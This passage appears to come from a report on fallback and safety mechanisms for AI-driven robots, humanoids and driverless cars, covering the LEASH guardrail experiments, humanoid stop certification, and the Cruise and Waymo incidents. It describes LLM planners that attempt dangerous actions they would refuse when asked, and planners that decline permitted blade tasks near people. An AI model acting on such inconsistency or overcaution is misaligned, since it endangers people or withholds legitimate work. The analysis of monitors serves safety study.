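| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% → 0% | 79.0% → 80.8% | 2 → 0 | 9 → 11 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% → 1.4% | 72.1% → 78.6% | 5 → 0 | 6 → 11 |
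| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% → 12.7% | 23.2% → 51.1% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not tested | not tested | 3 → 0 | 7 → 11 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% → 5.8% | 75.0% → 79.7% | 2 → 0 | 8 → 11 |
| Grok 4.7 | not tested | not tested | 10 → 5 | 3 → 7 |

With LEASH, overall harm fell for every model, and the total number of safe successes rose. But in the simulated memory tasks, GPT-6 Astra's safe successes dropped from 30 of 45 runs to 22, and GPT-6.1 Sol's dropped from 28 to 22. Astra caused no harm in these tasks with or without LEASH. LEASH also did not help Gemini 4 Argon react to sudden events. The model caused harm in 8 of 45 runs without LEASH and 9 with it.

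The zeros for the real arm are encouraging, but each comes from only 13 runs. If every run had a 20% chance of causing harm, about one in 18 sets of 13 runs would still show none. The four models with zeros also completed neither of the tasks that involved handling a blade near a person, with or without LEASH, mostly because they declined to start. When the researchers replaced the mannequin's arm with a phone or a power strip, they started immediately. Such caution prevents harm, but it would keep a robot from working alongside people if it led the robot to refuse every job near them.

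It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the gates, because the models without LEASH also had no safety policy to read. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of the gates and 13 written rules. In simulation, the task gate stopped only about half of the harmful requests, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol refused the rest themselves. Zhu and colleagues conclude that "the planner carries most of the safety load".

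The action and commit gates were reportedly right more than 98% of the time. This figure covers only actions that the gates approved, because an action that never ran has no outcome to observe. It therefore doesn't show how often the gates refused harmless actions. It also depends on the planner, since a gate that approved everything would look accurate if the planner rarely proposed anything dangerous.

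For GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, LEASH raised the average time per simulated run from 245 to 249 seconds. Each gate call takes 1.5 to 2 seconds and a task needs ten or more, so the calls alone should add at least 15 seconds. The average rose by only 4 seconds, probably because some runs ended early when the robot refused the task. A delay of 1.5 seconds hardly matters in a four-minute task, but a hand moving at 2 metres per second covers 3 metres in that time. The arm therefore still needs a fast check for people, as well as ordinary limits on its motion. Some of the harm from GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7 came from clumsy movements, such as hitting the table, and checking what a command means does little to prevent these.

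### Can a model's verdict be an invariant?

The main objection to these guardrails is that a check made by another model isn't an invariant. LEASH strictly enforces one condition, that no reviewed action runs unless its score is above the threshold. Like RCAN's confidence gate, this is a condition on a number, and it can hold even while the arm pours water into a socket. LEASH only estimates whether an action will violate the condition people care about, which is that the water stays in the cup.

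A second model may also make the same mistakes as the first. If a planner proposes something dangerous in 10% of tasks and the gate independently misses a tenth of those proposals, dangerous proposals get through in 1% of tasks. But if both models misread the same blurred image, the gate adds no protection. Sun and colleagues found that misidentified objects were the most common reason models failed to refuse, so shared mistakes are a concern.

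A check that measurably reduces risk is arguably still worth having where no exact rule exists. *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (Grover, 2026) provides some evidence for this. GPT-6 Astra controlled a small arm through software whose fixed checks limited only the range and speed of the arm's movements. Given 15 dangerous instructions, such as "put the knife in the toy basket", the model attempted all of them and completed four. Grover then showed the same model the images from the start of each trial and asked whether it would carry out the instruction. It declined all 15 dangerous instructions and accepted all 15 harmless ones used for comparison.

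The fixed limits worked as designed in those trials but prevented none of the harm. Asking the same model a single question would have prevented all of it, so even a check that shares the planner's weaknesses can help if the planner would otherwise not account for the danger. But Grover tested the question on recorded images rather than during a live run, and the hazards were obvious from the wording. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the check would work for hazards that the robot has to detect itself.

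I think the reply succeeds, as long as nobody treats the measured rate as a guarantee. RoboGuard's results show that a rate measured on one set of tasks may not hold for another, so a site would have to measure it again on its own tasks.

Sometimes an exact rule does exist, but it also forbids some safe movements. In a workshop where the power sockets never move, the owner could forbid the gripper to pass over them, whatever it is carrying. A monitor can check that from the arm's joint angles without identifying the object in the gripper, but the arm will have to go around the sockets even when its gripper is empty.

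## A factory humanoid: when cutting the power is itself dangerous

A check on a robot's plans is only useful if something can stop the robot when a plan fails the check. The surest way to stop most machines is to cut the power. But a two-legged robot that loses power mid-step falls over, and it may land on the person the stop was meant to protect.

Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, studied this problem at Siemens with a Unitree G1 humanoid that carries a one-inch cube between two workstations in a 3 by 1.5 metre cell. A conveyor closes off most of the cell's edge, and a light curtain guards the side that people can enter. The team built the cell's safety system from certified factory parts, then followed a stop signal through it to find where certification ends.

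### Why an unpowered machine counts as safe

The standard for the electrical equipment of machines, EN 60204-1, defines three categories of stop:

- **Category 0** cuts the power immediately.
- **Category 1** keeps the power on while the machine brakes, then cuts it.
- **Category 2** brakes the machine and leaves the power on.

A fixed arm or a cart needs no power or computation to stay safe once it has stopped. Ding and colleagues call such machines fail-passive. Some standards state this assumption explicitly. The draft scope of BSI's driverless-truck standard, *BS EN ISO 3691-4*, covers only trucks with at least three wheels "which remain stable in the absence of power".

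A balancing robot has an active safe state, meaning it is safe while it stands still with its motors on and its software constantly correcting its balance. Engineers know how to certify a stop that removes power, but this robot needs a controlled stop that keeps power on. There is no accepted way to certify that kind of stop, a problem called the fail-passive gap.

Spot also needs power to stand, but it tries to sit before its motors switch off. The G1 in this cell remains standing. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare the G1's stop to Category 1, but leave open whether and when the power goes off. If the power stays on, the stop fits Category 2 better.

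An abrupt halt can also knock a humanoid off balance, so braking harder doesn't always make it safer. If a stop request arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to finish the step before it can stand still.

### From the light curtain to the legs

When a person walks into the cell, the stop signal takes this route:

1. The light curtain detects the person.
2. A fail-safe input module passes the signal to the safety controller.
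3. The safety controller sends a stop message using PROFIsafe over industrial Wi-Fi.
4. A program on the robot's own computer receives the message. It is a software version of an industrial controller.
5. This program orders the robot's balancing policy to halt. The policy is the software that moves the legs and keeps the robot upright.
6. The policy brings the robot to a balanced standstill.

The parts in the first three steps can have a certified failure rate. A PROFIsafe connection can too, but only between certified devices, and the G1's computer has no safety rating. The last three steps therefore have no certified failure rate.

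The weakness at step 4 also affects the watchdog, because the same program receives stop messages and detects when they cease. If that program froze while the balancing policy kept running, the robot could keep walking. The safety controller would detect the missing replies, but it has no other way to stop the robot, since the cell deliberately has no switch that cuts the robot's power. The emergency-stop button uses the same route.

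Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes a related problem with an early version of its humanoid, Digit. The safety controller was outside the robot's body, and Digit would fall if it lost communication with the controller. Agility then put a safety controller on board. According to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*, Digit also gained a Category 1 stop and FSoE connections between its parts. NVIDIA and Agility are adding a computer with built-in safety functions to the system Digit uses to detect people, though third-party certification is still to come.

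A certified computer for receiving stop messages would close the gap at step 4 on the G1, but the balancing policy would still have to keep the robot upright.

### A failure rate for everything except the robot

To show what certification normally looks like, Ding and colleagues use a Siemens example of an emergency stop on an ordinary machine. Its last link is a pair of contactors, heavy-duty switches that cut the power. The figures are dangerous failures per hour, calculated under ISO 13849-1, a standard for safety-related control systems:

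| Part of the safety function | Ordinary machine | G1 cell |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Can be calculated |
| Evaluation by the safety controller | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | Can be calculated |
| Reaction | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | No figure exists |
| Total | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ | No figure exists |

The ordinary machine's total corresponds to about one dangerous failure in 15,500 years, well within the limit for SIL 3. The detection and evaluation figures are for the parts in that example, which has a stop button instead of a light curtain. Ding and colleagues have not yet calculated the figures for their own cell.

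Engineers can estimate how often a contactor will fail dangerously because it wears out predictably. The estimate depends on how many times the contactor can switch before failures become common, what share of those failures are dangerous and how often the machine will use it. If the contactor sticks, a second one can still cut the power, and a monitoring circuit detects the fault.

A balancing policy has no such number, because whether it keeps the robot upright depends on the phase of the step, the floor, any push, and the condition of the sensors and motors. The G1's policy is also proprietary, and nobody outside its maker knows how it behaves when something fails.

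Testing alone could hardly supply the figure. Suppose the robot has to stop once an hour, and each fall counts as a dangerous failure. To show with 95% confidence that falls are rarer than one in 10⁷ hours, a tester would have to run about 30 million stops without a fall, which would take 57 years at one stop a minute.

### How far the robot walks before it stops

The team also worked out how long a stop takes. Some of the times come from data sheets (specified), some from settings (configured) and some from tests (measured):

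| Step | Time in milliseconds | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain detects a person | 11 | Specified |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 | Configured |
| Safety controller runs its program | 15–40 | Measured |
| Stop message crosses the wireless link | 30–39 | Measured |
| The same link, at the watchdog's limit | Up to 192 | Configured |
| Robot's software receives the message | 5–20 | Measured |
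| Robot comes to a standstill | 300–1,000 | Measured |

Ding and colleagues give a worst case of about 1.1 seconds, based on the slowest measured wireless delay of 39 milliseconds. But the watchdog allows delays of up to 192 milliseconds, which would bring the total to 1.27 seconds.

China's first national standards for humanoids recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). If the G1 kept walking at that speed until the last moment, it would cover 0.56 metres in the first case and 0.64 in the second. It would cover less if it slowed steadily, but a robot in mid-step may not be able to slow steadily.

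The person may also be walking towards the robot. ISO 13855, the standard for positioning light curtains, assumes a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, so somebody who crosses the curtain could cover 2.04 metres in 1.27 seconds. If the robot is also moving towards the person, they close a gap of 2.67 metres before it stops. The standard adds an allowance for how far a person can reach in before the curtain reacts.

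The cell is only 3 metres long, so a curtain at its edge would be too close to many of the robot's possible positions unless the robot kept away from the open side. Ding and colleagues propose restricting both the robot's route and its speed. A faster network would help little, because the mechanical stop takes up to 1 second of the 1.27 seconds.

The researchers tested four communication failures three times each: switching off the access point, disconnecting its antenna, unplugging the wired connection and stopping the safety controller. The G1 reached a balanced standstill in all 12 trials, in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. The paper describes this as matching the time budget, but the watchdog limit and the slowest mechanical stop add up to 1.19 seconds, so the slowest trial took about a tenth of a second longer.

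Twelve successes show that the design can work, but if one stop in ten ended in a fall, there would still be a 28% chance of seeing no falls in 12 trials. The team has left tests of needless stops, lost data packets and stopping distance at different speeds to a later study.

### Predicting whether a stop will succeed

Ding and colleagues cite another approach, which three of them helped develop. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to predict whether a G1 could stop safely if the stop began now. For a robot in state x, they define

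V(x) = the probability that the robot reaches a stable standing pose within a time limit, without falling, hitting anything or overstraining a joint on the way

The network estimates V(x) as the robot works. If the estimate drops below a chosen threshold, the monitor is meant to start stopping the robot while a stop is still possible.

This is runtime assurance with a fallback that may fail. Mitsch and colleagues could prove that a wheeled robot always has room to brake, because a short formula describes its motion. No such calculation is practical for a humanoid with 29 joints, whose feet keep making and breaking contact with the floor. A small difference in friction or a slight push can also determine whether the same stop succeeds, so even a perfect monitor could give only a probability of success, and the network adds its own errors.

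To train the network, Sun and colleagues recorded a real G1 taking an object from a conveyor cart and carrying it away. They loaded moments from these recordings into a simulator, triggered a stop from each one and noted whether it succeeded. They took more samples from the kinds of moments the network had misjudged.

On five new recordings, the monitor recognised 94.1% of the unsafe states but raised false alarms in 30.0% of the safe ones. The safe and unsafe labels came from the simulator, so these figures measure how well the monitor agrees with the simulator, not how often a real robot would fall. In a separate simulated test, increasing the floor's grip reduced the share of unsafe states recognised from 88.8% to 74.7%.

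In most of the simulated failures, the robot stayed standing but its upper body hit something, because the stopping routine moves the arms to a standard pose without accounting for the surroundings. The danger was greatest when the robot was picking up or putting down the object, so a monitor that prevented every dangerous state might keep the robot from doing its job. A stopping routine that accounts for the conveyor might help more than a better prediction, and Sun and colleagues suggest using the failures to improve the routine. They have not yet let the monitor trigger stops.

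They also argue that the monitor can meet SIL 2 because a stricter threshold raised its accuracy on unsafe states above 99% in simulation, but a score on simulated states doesn't establish the failure rate of the whole safety function. A SIL also governs how engineers develop and check that function. At its strictest setting, the monitor still missed about one unsafe state in 160 and misclassified 38% of the safe ones. In a later paper, Ding and colleagues take the sounder view that such a monitor can reduce the risk but can't supply a certifiable failure rate by itself.

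A prediction can still help choose the least harmful response. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) uses one to choose between a learned stop and a fallback "damping policy" for when a safe stop looks impossible. *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) handles unavoidable falls by having the robot spread the impact and shield its fragile parts, which protects the robot more than people nearby.

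### Standards at the end of 2026

No published international standard yet sets safety requirements for balancing robots in factories. According to the proposal for one, which BSI published, the truck standard excludes these robots, the industrial robot standard doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and the service robot standard doesn't cover factories.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". ISO lists it as a committee draft under consultation. According to Novanta's *how global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, so publication would be due around mid-2028. DIN, the German standards body, lists a planned European version. The standard will apply only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public,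 and a second part will cover how companies integrate the robots into their sites.

China is moving faster, but its first six national standards mostly concern performance. They take effect on 1 April 2027 and require, for example, that a humanoid be able to walk steadily at 1 metre per second and update its measurements of its own body at least 200 times a second. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) reports that the industry ministry announced a consultation on 2 December 2026 on plans for mandatory standards, including standards for electrical and mechanical safety.

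Companies aren't waiting for these standards. Agility's earlier Digit robots had to work behind barriers, but the company designed the Digit 5 to work near people without barriers, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). The robot stops or sits when necessary to avoid a collision.

### What the protocol can still promise

With a certified receiver on the robot, PROFIsafe could guarantee, as it does on other factory machines, that the robot either receives the stop request or detects that communication has been lost, and that it does not restart without human action. In the Siemens cell, the safety controller holds the stop until an operator clears the light curtain or releases the stop button, and then acknowledges the stop on a control panel.

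For a balancing robot, "no restart" means only that the robot doesn't resume its task. It has to keep adjusting its joints to stay upright, and may have to take a step if somebody bumps into it. It can still fall long after a successful stop if a sensor or its software fails. Ding and colleagues therefore want sites to treat a fault in the balancing policy as a fall hazard and to protect people with physical safeguards.

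## Driverless cars: when stopping was the wrong response

Unlike a humanoid robot, a car doesn't fall over when its motor stops. But whether it is safe to stop depends on where the car is, because a stop that is harmless in a parking bay could kill people on a railway crossing.

Engineers call a driverless car's safe state its minimal risk condition. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, describes it as a stable, stopped condition that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. A UN forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless cars on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The UN uses the more modest term "mitigated risk condition", and a car must reach this condition by itself if its driver doesn't respond to a request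 to take over, as AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains.

Cars can reach this condition in several ways. Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned mostly by General Motors, ranked its cars' faults by how well the car could still drive. With a moderate fault, the car pulled over. With a worse one, it slowed gradually while avoiding places such as intersections, and with the worst, it stopped quickly in its lane. After a crash, the car chose between similar responses based on what it had hit and where.

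### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a pedestrian in San Francisco crossed a street against the signal and paused in front of a Nissan with a human driver. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of a Cruise car with nobody at the wheel. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, reconstructed what happened next in a report released by Cruise (2024). The times are in seconds before or after the Cruise car touched her:

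| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 35 km/h |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, at the last moment when a command to brake could prevent contact |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car detects that something occupies the space ahead, and starts to brake and steer right |
| 0 | The car hits her at 30 km/h |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
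| 1.83 | The car moves off again to pull over, with her underneath |
| 3.8 | Traction control reacts because her body is resisting the car's movement |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels triggers an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, about 6 metres from where it first stopped |

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The car pulled over because it had two facts wrong.

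The first error was about where the car had hit her. The collision system used her last known position, but her body was mostly hidden from the lidar, the laser sensors it relied on. They detected only a raised leg, bent towards the next lane, so the system classified the impact as being on the car's side. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side impact called for the milder response of stopping in the outermost lane.

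The second was the car's location. The car had already stopped in the outermost lane, which met the requirement, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so it drove on to look for an acceptable place to stop.

The car's failure to recognise her as a person made no difference at this stage because, as a sensible precaution, the collision system treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a pedestrian. So the design let a car drive on after hitting a pedestrian if it classified the collision as a side impact, and given its two errors, the car behaved as its designers intended.

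The car finally stopped because a check detected that its left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the car treated as a malfunction. The check had nothing to do with people and, like the Army vehicle's monitor, responded to a symptom without identifying the cause. It took effect four seconds after the car had moved off, and the car took another three seconds to stop.

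Exponent judged that a human driver probably couldn't have avoided hitting her either. But an alert driver would have noticed the impact and wouldn't have driven on without finding out what had happened.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the company had failed to tell officials about the dragging, according to Cruise. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars for a software change that would keep them still after a crash like this one. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service a year later. Rules that California adopted in April 2026 bar driverless cars from posing unreasonable risks, including that of "exacerbating injury", but don't define an unreasonable risk, according to Inside Global Tech.

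### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its driverless taxis drove in the affected area for at least part of the time between noon and 11 p.m.

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes it also requests confirmation from a remote assistant and waits for the answer before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

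Waymo said the cars coped for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., the requests began to far exceed their usual number, answers took longer, and some cars stood waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 p.m.

By then the cars had run into a shortage that no single car could have caused. Suppose, for illustration, that 800 cars are driving through a blackout, that each asks for help once every 20 minutes of driving, and that an assistant needs a minute to answer:

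| Assistants available | Cars standing still at any moment | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 38 | 1 minute |
| 30 | 200 | 6.7 minutes |

With a quarter fewer remote assistants, five times as many cars are stopped in the road. The queue stops growing at that point only because waiting cars don't reach any more dark traffic lights. It could be worse in a real city, since each stopped car may hold up others. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, much like deadlocked warehouse robots. The assistants may then need to free particular cars first, which is difficult if they treat each car independently.

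Waymo's published figures don't fully explain the backlog. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, or about 11 a minute if spread evenly over the eleven hours. The company has about 70 remote assistants, according to The Voice of San Francisco, and they could have handled that rate even if every crossing had required a request. Perhaps the requests were bunched together, each took a long time, or many assistants were busy with other cars. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

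Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety, called the event an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars (Fortune, 2025). That seems right for any one car, which did what its rule required. But the rule depended on a prompt answer, and nothing in Waymo's account suggests that the cars had another plan for when no answer came.

### What the stopped cars blocked

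Waymo's fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. The cars drove on after over 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve the cars in the remaining cases. Waymo notes that ordinary congestion caused some of the stops, so the total overstates the effect of the dark traffic lights.

The city's records are incomplete too, because its staff were busy with the emergency. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In three of them, Waymo cars got in the way of the fire department:

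- At 2:20 p.m., firefighters arriving at the burning substation had to move a Waymo that was blocking traffic.
- A disabled Waymo stopped an ambulance that had set out at 5:14 p.m. and delayed its arrival by 40 minutes.
- Shortly after 5:30 p.m., a Waymo blocked a fire crew on its way to another fire.

The first incident came well before the surge in requests, so the backlog can't account for all the trouble.

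The city had a hotline for such cases, but Waymo's surge slowed that too. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The surge therefore caused the procedure for preventing stuck cars and the procedure for clearing them to fail at the same time.

Suspending the service didn't clear the streets either. Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped taking passengers. An operator can stop sending cars out immediately, but the cars already on the road still have to drive somewhere.

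### What Waymo and California changed

Waymo can now tell its whole fleet that an area has lost power. Cars that reach a dark traffic light there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", a Waymo director told the hearing (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Staff also get an alert when requests about dark lights suddenly increase.

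This should prevent the same backlog, but it removes a check. The cars now have to decide for themselves at dark intersections during a blackout, when other drivers are likely to be at their most erratic. If the extra confirmation ever prevented a crash, the cars have lost that protection when it might matter most. Waymo hasn't published how often an assistant told a car to wait, which would show how useful the check was.

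Used Car News' *State DMV Adopts Autonomous Vehicle Regs* reports that California's new rules require companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. Local officials can also mark off an emergency area electronically, and driverless cars must avoid it. The emergency response rules took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

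An order to keep out of an area resembles the zones a warehouse controller imposes on its robots, and it applies to every car regardless of what the car's software has planned. But it helps only if the cars can move. During the blackout, the city twice messaged Waymo to avoid the area around the second fire, at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m. At 5:53 p.m., a dispatcher was still on hold, trying to have a car removed from that area.

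### More stoppages in 2026

On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars caught in holiday gridlock in San Francisco ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026). A car can't wait indefinitely with its computers and sensors on, because they drain its battery. The city's mayor then asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies, according to *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026). California still approved a large expansion of Waymo's service in August, according to *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California* (Sinkewicz, 2026).

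On 18 November, heavy rain flooded streets in the city. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, but at least two cars still got stuck, and the company paused the service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*.

Making the cars less cautious everywhere would not solve the problem, because they have also kept going where they should have stopped or turned away. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that, the same month, California barred Waymo from its freeways after its cars drove through construction zones.

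### How much these failures can show

These events are all failures that made the news, so they can show how a fallback goes wrong but not how often. Waymo told the March hearing that its cars have 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death in San Francisco than human drivers do. The company's figure is strong evidence that the cars protect people from crashes, but it wouldn't include a delayed ambulance, which isn't a crash.

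The definition of a minimal risk condition has the same limitation. It concerns the risk of a crash, which may be very low for a car stopped at a dark intersection. By that measure, the cars that held up the ambulance and the fire crews could all have been in their safe state.

### Choosing between fallbacks

The Cruise car would have stayed still under a stricter rule that forbids moving after any contact until a person has checked. A monitor could enforce this rule as easily as an emergency stop, and the car had detected the contact. But the rule would also keep a car on a railway crossing after a scraped bumper. Every such stop would need a person's attention, and during the blackout there weren't enough people to respond.

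Exceptions would solve these problems, but each one depends on a fact about the surroundings, such as whether somebody is under the car or a train is coming. The car must determine these facts with the same sensors and maps that misled the Cruise car. Once a rule depends on where the car should stop, a simple monitor that doesn't interpret the scene can no longer check it.

Designers can still decide in advance which mistake to prefer. Suppose they consider dragging a person 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes. The car should then pull over only if the chance that somebody is underneath is below one in 10,000. A car that has just hit something it can't identify can hardly establish that the chance is that low, so it should stay where it is.

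That comparison assumes that each blocked lane does about the same harm. One stopped car is a nuisance, but 200 can keep ambulances from getting through, and no car can detect this risk by itself. The operator can, because it knows how many cars it has in each area and how many assistants are on duty. In the example above, 30 assistants could keep up with 630 cars but not with 800. An operator could therefore enforce a limit of 630 cars in any area that might all lose power at the same time. The limit would have to be in place before a power cut, because the operator can't prevent one or quickly remove the cars already there. California's regulator can now limit fleet size when public safety requires it, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.
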